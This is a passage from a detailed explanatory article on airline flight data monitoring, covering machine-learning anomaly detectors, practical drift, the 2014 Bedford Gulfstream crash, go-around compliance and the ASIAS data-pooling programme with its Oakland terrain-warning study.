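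An expert judged many of these flights operationally significant, but most were merely rare. For example, only 1 per cent of crews lowered the gear before setting flaps to 10 degrees, which is an acceptable way to slow down. Several groups of flagged flights came from aircraft with faulty sensors, which was useful for maintenance. The significant cases included an approach in gusts of up to 70 miles per hour and another in which the aircraft's height fluctuated below the glide path until about five miles from landing. Two older detectors missed both approaches. The study did not compare MKAD with an airline's exceedance software.

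Matthews and colleagues later showed flagged flights to four experts, including a retired airline captain. The flight with the suspected mode confusion ranked 13th of 19,243 landings at one airport. Another flight, ranked 11th of 439 departures, began to lose speed about 30 seconds after take-off because the pilot held the nose too high. The aircraft slowed to 12 knots above its estimated stalling speed before the pilot lowered the nose.

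In both cases, the experts were less interested in the higher-ranked flights, which had strong winds, an uncommon departure direction or rarely used autopilot modes. The rank measures how unusual a flight is, which can be quite different from how close it came to an accident.

An airline could have caught the slow departure with a rule on the margin above stalling speed, but nobody had thought to write one until the detector's result suggested it. The researchers then used the flight as a pattern to search 9,543 flights at an airport with unusual take-off procedures. They found 4, 17 or 69 matches, depending on how close a resemblance they required. An airline therefore has to define a newly discovered event before it can track how often the event occurs, as it does for any exceedance.

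### ClusterAD: looking for flights with few neighbours

Lishuai Li and colleagues developed Cluster-based Anomaly Detection, or ClusterAD, which represents each flight as a single point. It lines up all flights at a common moment, such as touchdown, and takes the same readings from each at the same intervals. Nine parameters recorded every second for 90 seconds give 810 numbers, which serve as the point's coordinates. Similar flights therefore lie close together.

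DBSCAN, a clustering method, then starts a cluster from a flight that has enough neighbours within a set distance. It adds those neighbours, then the neighbours of any that also have enough of their own, and repeats this until the cluster stops growing. Flights that belong to no cluster are outliers. The analyst doesn't have to specify the number of clusters, so the method can separate several normal ways of flying, such as take-offs at full and reduced power. It is poor at detecting switch changes in the wrong order, which MKAD was designed to find.

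*Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, by Das, Li and colleagues, tested both detectors on 25,519 landings at a European airport, all by one type of narrow-body aircraft. The researchers used only the last six nautical miles of each flight. The airline's exceedance software found a level 3 event, the most severe of its three levels, on 729 flights, or 2.9 per cent. The researchers set the detectors to flag roughly the most unusual 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of flights.

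The "by chance" columns in the table show how many level 3 flights each detector would be expected to flag if it had picked the same number of flights at random.

| Setting | ClusterAD flagged | Level 3 among them | By chance | MKAD flagged | Level 3 among them | By chance | Flights both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 39 | 8 | 203 | 12 | 6 | 33 |
| 3% | 753 | 93 | 22 | 704 | 31 | 20 | 147 |
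| 5% | 1,271 | 143 | 36 | 1,206 | 53 | 34 | 355 |
| 10% | 2,539 | 220 | 73 | 2,483 | 86 | 71 | 955 |

ClusterAD found flights with serious exceedances at three to five times the chance rate. This makes sense because most crews fly close to the airline's targets, so a flight far from the typical values is often far from the targets too. MKAD did little better than chance at the 10 per cent setting. Even at that setting, ClusterAD missed 509 of the 729 flights with serious exceedances and MKAD missed 643. At least 423 were missed by both, so an airline that replaced its limits with these detectors would miss most of the flights with serious exceedances.

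The detectors also flagged thousands of flights without a level 3 exceedance. Some may have involved hazards for which the airline had no rule, but many were simply uncommon. Visual landings made up 12 per cent of all flights but 57 per cent of those that MKAD flagged at the 10 per cent setting. MKAD also flagged 103 of the 568 automatic landings, compared with 20 for ClusterAD, because automatic landings involve more switch changes. ClusterAD flagged more flights with corrupted data than MKAD did.

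On close examination, some flights that ClusterAD flags have shown approaches that were too fast or too high, unusual pitch changes and abnormal flap settings. But nobody has a complete list of the hazardous flights in an airline's data, so researchers can't calculate what share a detector finds. Matthews and colleagues considered using exceedances in place of that list but rejected the idea, because tuning a detector this way would only make it better at finding what airlines already detect.

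### Updating the clusters as flights arrive

Airlines typically analyse their data every month. Re-clustering several years of flights each time takes a lot of computing, but an old model may produce false alarms or miss anomalies as flying changes. In *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore built a clustering method that updates its clusters with each new batch of flights.

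It first fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds to past flights. Each cloud has a centre, a shape and a weight that reflects how many flights belong to it. Together they give every flight a likelihood, and the analyst chooses a cut-off that makes outliers of, say, the least likely 0.1 per cent. When a new batch arrives, the method:

1. scores the new flights against the existing clusters and sets aside those below the cut-off;
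2. searches the new and old outliers for dense groups, which become new clusters;
3. adjusts the centre, shape and weight of every cluster to include the new flights, and merges any clusters that have become alike.

The team tested this on 10,674 take-offs by an airline's Boeing 777 fleet over 11 months. Crews' procedures had not changed much in that time, so the researchers simulated a change by removing nearly all the flights in one cluster from the initial data and feeding them back in five batches. The method recovered the missing cluster, which consisted of heavier aircraft that used more power and departed straight ahead. Updating took about 1 per cent as long as re-clustering all the data.

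It flagged 14 outliers, 12 of which conventional clustering also flagged. Five of the 14 were take-offs with high power for a fairly light aircraft, similar to the combination described earlier. Three had implausible readings from the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the air, probably because of a recording or equipment fault. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the results with exceedances, and they left further expert review and checks against airlines' existing tools to later work.

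The airline's expert was also interested in the normal flights. In two of the three clusters, pitch and climb rate tended to peak twice, which suggested that pilots were raising the nose in two stages. The expert thought this might be a problem and wanted to know whether training or procedures needed to change. An outlier detector would not flag such a common habit, but a plot of the clusters showed it.

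### Tracing a known exceedance back to its beginnings

Some researchers start from an exceedance that airlines already count and look for what led up to it. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, gives the example of an airline with 280 aircraft that flags about 900 moderate or severe exceedances a day, far too many for people to investigate one by one.

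Janakiraman, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applied a neural network to data from Airbus A319s and A320s, including about 500 flights that were too fast around 1,000 feet on the approach. The training labels marked which flights had this exceedance but not when the trouble began. The network processed each flight in about 100 steps, starting 25 nautical miles from the runway. At each step it estimated the probability of the exceedance from the data up to that point, and the highest estimate became the score for the whole flight.

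Training pushed every estimate towards zero on ordinary flights and pushed at least one estimate towards 100 per cent on each flight with the exceedance. A sudden rise therefore marks a possible precursor. Janakiraman removed airspeed and closely related readings from the data because the network could otherwise have used them to predict high speed.

On flights it had not seen before, the network had an area under the curve of 0.98, which means it would score a random flight with the exceedance higher than a random flight without it 98 per cent of the time. Such a network could still raise many false alarms if it ran during flights, one of the uses Janakiraman suggested. If 100 of 10,000 approaches will be too fast, and the network catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will give 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones.

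The main precursor was setting the flaps late. About 85 per cent of ordinary flights had their flaps at the final setting one nautical mile before the 1,000-foot point, compared with 12 per cent of those that were too fast. Flaps add drag, so setting them late could keep an aircraft fast, but a crew may also delay the flaps because the aircraft is already too fast. On one flight, a high speed setting had raised engine power about 10 miles out, well before the flaps were late. Janakiraman blamed late flaps for the excess speed on some flights, but wrote that it was not clear whether they caused the overall pattern.

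In one false alarm, speed rose after a similar setting, but the crew's later corrections brought it back to normal in time, so the network had detected a real problem. In another, the flaps were late but the speed stayed normal throughout. The method can find new ways a known exceedance can develop, but someone must define the exceedance first.

### Daily use and research

Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that airlines' programmes still relied on exceedance detection. Researchers tested MKAD, ClusterAD, the incremental method and the precursor model on archived recordings. Janakiraman wanted the precursor model tuned further before it went into service.

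The US national programme has since adopted machine learning. The FAA has deployed ASIAS 3.0, its modernised system for pooled airline data, and the Aviation Safety Intelligence Platform (ASIP) for its own safety work. ICAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper the United States presented in June, describes how the two systems flag anomalies for analysts who study problems such as near mid-air collisions. Analysts can also query the data in ordinary language through "Ask ASIP", an assistant that uses a large language model.

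The paper also proposes using language-processing software to search millions of documents, including voluntary safety reports and maintenance logs, for recurring themes. Reports could help explain events such as the suspected mode confusion, where the recording shows which buttons the crew pressed but not what they expected to happen. Matthews and colleagues wanted to use written reports in this way but often had no access to them. The FAA's paper does not say how many hazards the new tools have found or how often they raise false alarms. It presents them as support for safety experts, who still make the decisions.

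### When drift becomes the new normal

A detector that learns from recent flights may learn to treat practical drift as normal flying. The risk is greatest if the detector always flags a fixed share of flights. An airline that investigates the most unusual 1 per cent of flights each month will have the same number to investigate whether its crews are getting better or worse.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting their cut-off once, from the initial data, so the number of outliers can rise. But their clusters still move. After each batch, the centre of a cluster becomes

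new centre = (1 − w) × old centre + w × average of the new flights,

where w is the new flights' share of all the flights in the cluster so far. In effect, the centre is the average of every flight the cluster has ever included.

A simpler detector that measures only landing speed shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose speeds vary from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 4 knots, and the detector flags any landing more than three standard deviations faster than its baseline. At first it flags 0.13 per cent of landings. The average speed then rises by 0.1 knots a month, for a total of 6 knots over five years.

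| Baseline after five years | Average it treats as normal, compared with the start | Landings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | No change | 6.7% |
| All earlier months | 3.0 knots faster | 0.6% |
| Previous 12 months | 5.4 knots faster | 0.2% |

The share of flagged landings grows about fiftyfold with the fixed baseline but barely changes with the 12-month baseline, because the latter lags the crews' current behavior by about six months however long the drift continues. Averaging all earlier months makes the baseline change more slowly, but it also mixes slow and fast years, which widens the range that looks normal.

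Incremental clustering can also start treating drift as normal in a single step. If a few crews adopt the same shortcut, their flights may first appear as outliers. Once enough of these flights lie close together, the method groups them into a new cluster and stops flagging them as outliers. In the Boeing 777 test, a flight needed only about five near neighbours to start a new cluster. The method sends new clusters to safety experts along with the outliers, so an airline could treat each new cluster as a warning until someone explains it.

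One remedy is to keep a fixed reference period and compare every later month with it, as an airline can do with its exceedance rate. The updating model can still run alongside it to detect unusual individual flights. This may not take much storage, because Zhao and colleagues' method saves only a description of each cluster, not the recordings. An airline that has to destroy its old flight data could still keep a description of how its crews flew five years ago.

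A frozen reference becomes less useful as the airline buys new aircraft or changes its routes and procedures, because these changes make flights differ from the reference in ways unrelated to risk. Zhao and colleagues recommend rebuilding their model from all the data once there are about as many new flights as original ones. That would be a good time to compare the old and new clusters and explain every difference before replacing the reference.

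The reference period may also have been unsafe. If pilots were already raising the nose in two stages, freezing that year's data as the reference would make the habit count as normal. Experts therefore need to review the normal clusters as well as the outliers. Matthews and colleagues keep the work manageable by grouping similar anomalies and showing experts a few examples from each group. The experts' verdicts can also help train a detector to rank significant flights above merely rare ones.

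But experts who work at the airline may be used to the same shortcuts as its crews. An outside reviewer would be more likely to question those shortcuts, especially when given the written procedures and the aircraft's physical limits. Exceedance limits also help, because a descent rate limit of 1,000 feet per minute stays the same even if every crew starts to descend faster.

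## Can routine flight data reveal a slow slide in practice?

A written procedure can be a fixed reference for detecting practical drift, but only if following it leaves a trace in the recording and someone looks for that trace. Evidence of a skipped safety check built up on a memory card for nine months before a fatal crash at Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014.

### The Bedford crash

On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Hanscom Field in Bedford and caught fire in a ravine. All seven people on board died. The crew had tried to take off with the gust lock on. The lock holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still so that wind cannot damage them while the aircraft is parked.

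According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the report of the US accident investigators, the pilots should have released the lock before starting the engines. The control check on the next checklist would have exposed the mistake, but the crew did not do it. In this check, a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder from stop to stop to confirm that they are free.

Gulfstream had also designed the lock to keep the throttles almost closed, but they could move three to four times as far as intended, enough for the jet to reach take-off speed. When the pilot tried to raise the nose, the controls did not move, and he called out seven times that the lock was on. The crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the take-off within about 11 seconds of his first call. They started braking after about 10 seconds but left the power on for another four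 seconds.

The jet's quick access recorder held data from 176 take-offs since 31 August 2013, all by the same two pilots. Investigators counted a control check as complete if the pilots moved all three sets of controls from stop to stop, and as partial if they moved only one or two that way. Of the 175 take-offs that preceded the crash, 2 followed a complete check, 16 followed a partial one and 157 followed no check. The NTSB says the pilots skipped the complete check 98 per cent of the time, though 173 out of 175 is closer to 99 per cent.

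The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* lists which take-offs had a check. Grouping the take-offs in blocks of 25 shows how the habit changed.

| Take-offs | Complete checks | Partial checks | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 26–50 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| 51–75 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 76–100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 101–125 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| 126–150 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 151–175 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

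Half of the 18 checks came in the first 25 of the 175 take-offs. If the checks had been spread at random, the chance of so many coming that early would be well under one in a thousand. Both pilots took a refresher course in September 2013, within three weeks of the start of the recording, yet the checks became rarer afterwards.

Most of the drift had probably happened before the recording began. A contract pilot who had flown with one of the two men several years earlier remembered him making a complete check before every flight, though he may have been more careful with a stranger. By the autumn of 2013, he and his usual colleague were omitting the complete check on 23 of 25 take-offs. A chart of the omission rate would have shown a rise from 92 to 100 per cent, too small to look like much of a trend. To see the problem, analysts would have needed to compare the rate with the written procedure,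 under which it should have been zero, and a few weeks of data would have been enough.

The usual exceedance limits would not have caught the habit of not completing the check. On each of the 175 earlier take-offs, the elevators began to move normally at 60 to 80 knots, so the lock was off and an incomplete check made no difference to the flight. A detector trained only on this aircraft's recordings might have done worse, by flagging the two take-offs with a complete check as unusual.

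### Who could have read the card?

SK Travel, which employed the crew, had one aircraft and three staff: the two pilots and a flight attendant. It had no flight data monitoring programme. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures, was one of the two pilots who were skipping the check.

Outsiders had few chances to notice the problem. The company had last used a contract pilot in May 2013, more than a year before the crash. It had passed voluntary safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the second auditor did not watch a flight because none was scheduled. The auditor accepted the pilots' annual simulator tests as evidence that they used checklists properly. The NTSB doubted that even watching a flight would have revealed the full extent of the problem.

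The company could have joined a voluntary monitoring programme for business jets, which had existed since 2005. But the results might have changed nothing if they had gone only to the chief pilot. They needed to reach someone outside the cockpit, such as the owners, who had warned in the operations manual that pilots could lose their jobs for wilfully ignoring procedures.

The role of the manufacturer's own monitoring is less clear. Tom Huff, Gulfstream's aviation safety officer, said in a talk reported by NBAA (2020) that this programme had revealed the missing checks, but the NTSB describes reviewing the card itself. Both accounts concern the investigation after the crash. Huff said the finding "changed the complexion of this investigation entirely", because the omission was evidently a habit rather than a single lapse.

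The NTSB thought procedural drift had probably played a part. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may come to see it as unimportant. Two pilots who nearly always fly together can drop it without anyone objecting, whereas an airline pilot often flies with strangers and has to work in a standard way. But the NTSB also cited observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, and crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49 per cent of them.

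How often pilots check the flight controls matters to aircraft designers as well as safety managers. When the NTSB asked how the gust lock met the rule that pilots must receive an unmistakable warning, Gulfstream answered in part that a pilot doing the check would find the controls locked. That safeguard depends on how often pilots do the check, but the NTSB could find no figures for business aviation, so it asked NBAA to measure the rate.

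### The wider study of control checks

NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015. The data came from existing monitoring programmes, which removed identifying details.

The analysts first calculated how far each control surface had to move to count as fully deflected, allowing for sensor error and small differences in how mechanics had adjusted the controls. A check was valid if the surface passed that minimum in both directions. If every surface the manufacturer listed had a valid check, the flight was normal. If only some did, the check was partial.

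| Result | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partial check | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| No check | 2,923 | 2.03% |
| Either | 25,381 | 17.66% |

The figure for flights with no check is a more reliable sign of neglect than the figure for partial checks. The partial group may include pilots who never touched the rudder pedals and others who pressed them almost far enough. A full check might also look partial if a quick movement reached the stop between two recorded samples. NBAA also found that manufacturers described the check in different ways, so some crews may have misunderstood it.

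The crash seems to have had a limited effect. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 per cent before it and 1.47 per cent afterwards, but had risen to 2.03 per cent by the end of 2015. Some of the fall may have come before the crash, since the highest monthly figure, 6.29 per cent, was in January 2013. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB had published its final report, 17.58 per cent of flights still had a partial check or none, almost exactly the average for the whole study.

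NBAA could count only flights by operators with a monitoring programme, which it estimated were 1 per cent of business aircraft operators. SK Travel would not have been in the sample. Companies that choose to monitor their flights are probably more careful than average, so the true rate of missed checks was probably higher, but the study cannot confirm this.

The totals also don't show how many crews were responsible. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016), a Flight Safety Foundation article, appeared under a summary saying that nearly a fifth of business pilots habitually neglected the checks. But NBAA counted flights, not pilots. The aircraft in its sample averaged 379 flights each. If the crews of nine of them had skipped the check as often as the Bedford pilots did, they would account for all 2,923 flights with no check. The total would be the same if every crew forgot about once in 49 flights.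 Someone needs to talk to a few crews in the first case, while a better checklist or a cockpit reminder would make more sense in the second. A breakdown by aircraft, with the identities still hidden, could have shown which case was closer to the truth.

It still would not have shown whether the crews forgot the checks, were in a hurry or thought them pointless. An airline's gatekeeper could have asked them, but NBAA's analysts could not, because they had only anonymous, combined data.

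### Landing when the rule says go around

Skipping a control check is hard to defend because the check is quick and carries almost no risk. Landing from an unstable approach, one outside set limits such as those for speed and descent rate, is harder to judge. Most airlines require crews to go around instead, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. The rule typically applies below 1,000 feet in cloud and below 500 feet in clear weather.

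Crews rarely follow the policy of going around when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, drew on earlier analyses in which 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and only about 3 per cent of those ended in a go-around. At the higher rate, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would go around from about 1,200 of them.

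The published figures have barely changed in over a decade. Donoghue (2012), in *The Rare Go-Around*, cited studies by Airbus and the FAA that put compliance at 2 to 3 per cent. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), an opinion column, gives 3 to 5 per cent, based on historical ASIAS data rather than a new measurement. In August 2026 the British regulator, the UK CAA, warned in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that more crews were landing from unstable approaches. It gave no rate, so more flights or fuller reporting could explain part of the increase.

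An airline that looked only for trends could easily miss this. If 97 per cent of unstable approaches continue to a landing every year, a control chart centred on the historical average will stay flat. As with the control checks, analysts will see the problem only if they compare practice with the rule.

That comparison is difficult here because many monitoring programmes use a different threshold from the rule. Most airlines require a go-around if a single measure is outside its limit. Blajev and Curtis learned that airlines' software typically reported an approach only when more than one measure was outside its limit, and ASIAS requires more than two. A crew that lands after exceeding one limit may therefore have broken the airline's rule without appearing in its statistics. The published compliance figures may leave out many minor breaches and are likely to include mainly the more serious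 ones.

Managers often don't know their own airline's compliance rate. Blajev and Curtis analysed a survey of 128 managers, 116 of whom (91 per cent) worked for companies with flight data monitoring. Only 54 of those 116 gave a compliance rate from the monitoring data, and their answers averaged 44 per cent. A few airlines may really do that well, since a couple told the researchers that their compliance was close to 100 per cent. But the answers ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and the researchers suspected that many were wrong, though they had no way to check. The managers who took part were probably also more interested in the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

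### Have crews drifted, or is the rule too strict?

Those who blame the crews can point out that landing safely after an unstable approach encourages bad habits, which is why the UK CAA calls continuing such approaches "insidious". Its data from 2024 and 2025 indicate that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. Most of these events are hard landings, landings too far along the runway and tail strikes, not crashes.

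Estimates of how often unstable approaches contribute to accidents vary widely. The UK CAA quotes older data from the Flight Safety Foundation in which they were a factor in 66 per cent of approach and landing accidents. Kaya, in *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, cites 16 per cent, from the airline association IATA for 2012 to 2016. If 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, the first figure would make them about 47 times as likely as stable ones to end in such an accident, and the second about 4.6 times. Unstable approaches are more dangerous on either estimate, but some of the extra risk may come from conditions such as gusty winds, which can both destabilise an approach and spoil the landing.

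Pilots' own accounts also give some support to the idea of drift. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach or go-around. Pilots who had experienced both described one, chosen at random. On a scale from 1 to 6, those who recalled landing gave an average of 4.15 to the statement that they should not have made that decision, compared with 1.43 for those who recalled going around. Yet most of the landings had been normal. Fewer than half of the pilots who had landed said their company reprimanded pilots for flying unstable approaches.

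But drift implies that practice once matched the rule. The figures show a large gap that has lasted for years and do not show when it opened or whether crews ever complied. The written limit may have been unrealistic from the start.

Critics of the rule argue that it treats very different approaches alike. An aircraft that is slightly fast but slowing down, with a long dry runway ahead, must go around just like one that is far too fast for a short wet runway. Pilots in the survey thought they should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could correct their speed or descent rate as late as about 500 feet. The Foundation's guidance was inconsistent. It required an ordinary approach in clear weather to be stable by 500 feet, but let an aircraft circling to land keep turning until 300 feet.

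Going around also has risks. The aircraft is low, and the crew must quickly change its power and configuration, which they rarely practise doing unexpectedly. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. ALG JSAIT, a US safety team that used ASIAS data, found that go-arounds typically involved more exceedances when crews didn't begin them at the missed approach point, where crews climb away under the published procedure.

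If every crew obeyed the rule, a million approaches would produce 40,000 go-arounds instead of 1,200. If one in ten go-arounds is potentially hazardous, that would mean 4,000 potentially hazardous go-arounds instead of 120. The real increase would probably be smaller. Crews who expected to go around might slow down earlier and so have fewer unstable approaches, and they would get better at a manoeuvre they performed more often. The rule improves safety only if it prevents more harm on landing than it causes in go-arounds. The UK CAA's ratio of 80 to 100 does not show whether it does, because it does not compare landing from an unstable approach with going around from the same one.

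Crews do seem to use some judgement. Among the pilots assigned an event at random, 20 per cent of those who described a go-around reported wind shear, compared with 13 per cent of those who described landing. For a wet or otherwise contaminated runway, the figures were 12 and 6 per cent. But 47 per cent of each group reported an excessive descent rate. These are memories, sometimes of events years earlier, and pilots who went around may remember the dangers more clearly.

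The rule is probably too strict for some approaches, and crews are probably too willing to continue others. Strictness alone does not justify a compliance rate of 3 per cent, because the approaches that crews continue include the most dangerous ones. Requiring a go-around in many harmless cases may make pilots more likely to ignore the rule when an approach is dangerous.

Safety bodies have proposed different remedies. The Foundation concluded that its guidance might encourage go-arounds from very low-risk approaches, and drafted a revision for airlines to try. Premium on Safety (2020) describes the Foundation's proposal for a final decision point at 300 feet, lower than the two usual decision points. The UK CAA is wary of lower limits because clear weather does not slow an aircraft down, and letting crews stabilise later on visual approaches may lead to more rushed approaches. It wants airlines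 to find out why their crews continue unstable approaches, using recorded data together with safety reports and crews' own explanations.

Airlines already hold much of the data needed to test the limits. They could sort unstable approaches by the size of the deviation, the height at which the aircraft became stable and the length of the runway, then compare the landings with go-arounds begun in similar conditions. If the few airlines that report nearly full compliance have fewer hard landings and overruns than similar airlines, without a matching rise in problems during go-arounds, that would be good evidence for enforcing the rule as written.

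## What does pooling the data of many airlines add?

Suppose an event happens once in 100,000 flights. An airline with 120,000 flights a year should expect 1.2 cases a year. If the cases are independent, it will see none in about 30 per cent of years, and even after the risk doubles it will see none in about 9 per cent. If the airline investigates only when it counts four or more cases in a year, chance will raise a false alarm about one year in 30, but the airline will miss the doubling in nearly four years out of five. In a pool of 10 million flights, the same doubling would raise the expected count from 100 to 200. The standard deviation at the old rate is 10, so the rise would be unmistakable.

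Pooled data can also show where the events happen. If 40 of the 200 cases occurred at one airport and 20 airlines shared its traffic equally, each airline would have about two cases there and little reason to suspect the airport.

A problem at a single airline is harder to see in pooled data. If the rate at the airline with 120,000 flights rose tenfold, the airline would have about 12 cases a year instead of 1.2 and should notice the change itself. The national total would rise only from 100 to about 111, or roughly one standard deviation, so an airline still needs its own monitoring.

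In August 2006, the crew of a Comair regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. It was the first fatal accident of its kind in 20 years. *Preventive Fusion* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that the FAA later found 116 earlier events involving wrong-runway departures. Its analysts used text-mining software to search 5.4 million records in ten days. Jay Pardee, who directed the FAA's safety analysis office, thought that any single airline's records would probably have revealed at most one of the events.

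But the analysts found those events because they knew from the crash what to look for. Most of the records they searched came from national databases of accidents, incidents and voluntary reports, so much of the data was already in one place, but no one had recognised the pattern.

### How ASIAS works

The FAA and the aviation industry launched ASIAS in October 2007. Many airlines were wary of giving sensitive data to the agency that regulates them, so MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, acts as a trusted third party. At first the airlines insisted on keeping the data on servers at their own sites. MITRE's analysts queried those servers over a network, and software sent back encrypted, de-identified aggregates. The FAA (2020) told Congress that this setup made analysis inefficient, and that the airlines agreed to a central system as trust grew. Under the ASIAS rules, each airline still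 owns its data, no other member can see it directly, and no one may use it to punish people.

An executive board of FAA and industry members originally set priorities and authorised studies. In 2024 ASIAS became part of a wider structure under the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which now oversees the integrity of each analysis. A working group first examines possible hazards, and another team then decides which to enter in a national register and study further.

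The analysts track known risks, such as unstable approaches and terrain warnings, with standard metrics. They also produce benchmarks, which let an airline compare its rate with the de-identified average for all members. If a pattern needs explaining, they may carry out a directed study, which combines several kinds of data with advice from pilots, controllers and engineers. Michael Basehore, the FAA's ASIAS manager, expected this work to resemble an accident investigation, even though no accident had happened.

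The remedies usually come from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and industry formed in 1997. Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, and ASIAS analysts then use metrics to check whether they are working. According to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the latest 22 of CAST's more than 100 measures were based on ASIAS data. According to ASIAS, CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident, in 2014.

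Besides flight recordings, analysts use ASAP reports, which airline staff file voluntarily under an Aviation Safety Action Program. In the early years, airlines removed the identifying details from both, so analysts could not match a report to the recording of the same flight. They could only compare groups of reports with groups of flights.

In 2015 members agreed to let MITRE combine their data flight by flight, a process called fusion. Analysts join the radar traces from departure, cruise and arrival into a single path, then add the flight recording, any reports from the pilots or controllers, and the weather. The system encrypts and removes flight-specific details before it combines the sources. In 2020 the FAA still described fusion as manual and laborious, and was planning a new system to automate it. In 2021 ASIAS completed a study of faults in the radio beams that guide aircraft to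 the runway, which it says was possible only with fused data.

The pool has grown quickly:

| Date | Airlines | Recorded flights | Written reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 7 | Under 1 million | Not given |
| August 2009 | 22 | Over 5 million | Over 50,000 |
| March 2020 | 45 | Over 31 million | About 500,000 |

The 2007 airline count refers to signed agreements. According to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, only four airlines initially agreed to share their data. ASIAS's latest membership figures list 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators, and 17 helicopter operators.

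By 2018 the participating airlines accounted for 99 per cent of US airline operations, but analysts didn't necessarily have recordings of 99 per cent of flights. In 2009, for example, an airline could join by sharing flight data, written reports or both.

### The terrain warnings near Oakland

A terrain warning system alerts the crew when the aircraft is too close to the ground or approaching it too fast. By late 2007, pilots were complaining in ASAP reports about the number of alerts they received on approach to airports near mountains. Tim Logan, then in charge of operational safety at Southwest Airlines, told Rosenkrans that some of the airline's crews had decided there was no immediate hazard and did not respond.

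In December 2007 the board approved ASIAS's first directed study, which examined these alerts. Recordings from the participating airlines showed where each alert had occurred, and terrain maps gave the height of the ground below. Radar data showed the usual paths of arriving aircraft and the air traffic control sectors they crossed.

Each sector has a minimum vectoring altitude, the lowest altitude at which controllers may direct an aircraft by radar. The FAA bases it on a required clearance of 1,000 or 2,000 feet above obstacles. A plane can keep that clearance and still get an alert, because the warning system also responds to how fast the ground is rising beneath the aircraft.

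Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 knots towards a ridge, and the ground rises 2,000 feet over two nautical miles. The aircraft covers that distance in 29 seconds, so its height above the ground shrinks at more than 4,000 feet per minute. That can set off an alert even though the aircraft will clear the ridge by 1,000 feet.

At one airport that Pardee did not name, analysts found at least six aircraft among a single day's arrivals that had descended below the minimum altitude in one sector. They then filtered the flight data for the same arrival path and confirmed that the alerts came from it. Controllers had told some crews to make very sharp turns or descend quickly, which made it harder to level off in time.

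The analysts also found that several minimum altitudes were poorly designed for the surrounding terrain. Don Gunther, a Continental Airlines vice president who co-chaired the ASIAS board, said airlines would not have discovered this from their own alerts. Even if an airline had, only the FAA could have changed the altitudes. The FAA first identified the pattern near Oakland, California, and then searched for it at all US airports certified for airline service.

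The study led to three remedies. The FAA would correct the minimum altitudes where necessary. It would also introduce approaches based on more precise navigation, one of which it tested at Oakland, so that aircraft followed a consistent path around high ground. It also urged airlines to update the software and terrain maps in their warning systems and to install GPS receivers. In 2009 Pardee predicted that these measures together could eliminate more than 98 per cent of the unnecessary alerts.

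The FAA's altitudes were only part of the problem. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) says that newer software could significantly reduce most of the unwanted alerts. Raising the minimum altitudes was originally meant to give extra margin to aircraft that could not use that software or fly the new approaches. A later presentation to ICAO's safety group for the Americas also identified old software as a significant cause of false terrain alerts on landing. CAST had already recommended updating the software, and airlines could have done so without a national study.

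CAST and the FAA do not appear to have published before-and-after counts to test the 98 per cent forecast, either for Oakland or nationally. CAST's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018) has the nearest thing to a result, which is that 32 airports still had at least three terrain warnings and a rate above 5 per 100,000 flights between August 2013 and August 2014. CAST planned to keep working until every airport certified for airline service had fewer than three warnings, or a rate below that threshold, for two consecutive data cycles.

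CAST ended the work in August 2017 because warnings had fallen at every airport it was monitoring, though some airports may not have met its target. The FAA has also reported a drop in nuisance alerts, without giving a figure. The remedies probably helped, but airlines were also replacing older aircraft and software, so a fall in alerts would not show how much the new altitudes and approaches had contributed.

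### The harder case of collision warnings

Most airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft. If another aircraft becomes a collision threat, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Several airlines had studied these advisories in their own data, and in October 2008 the ASIAS board ordered a national study.

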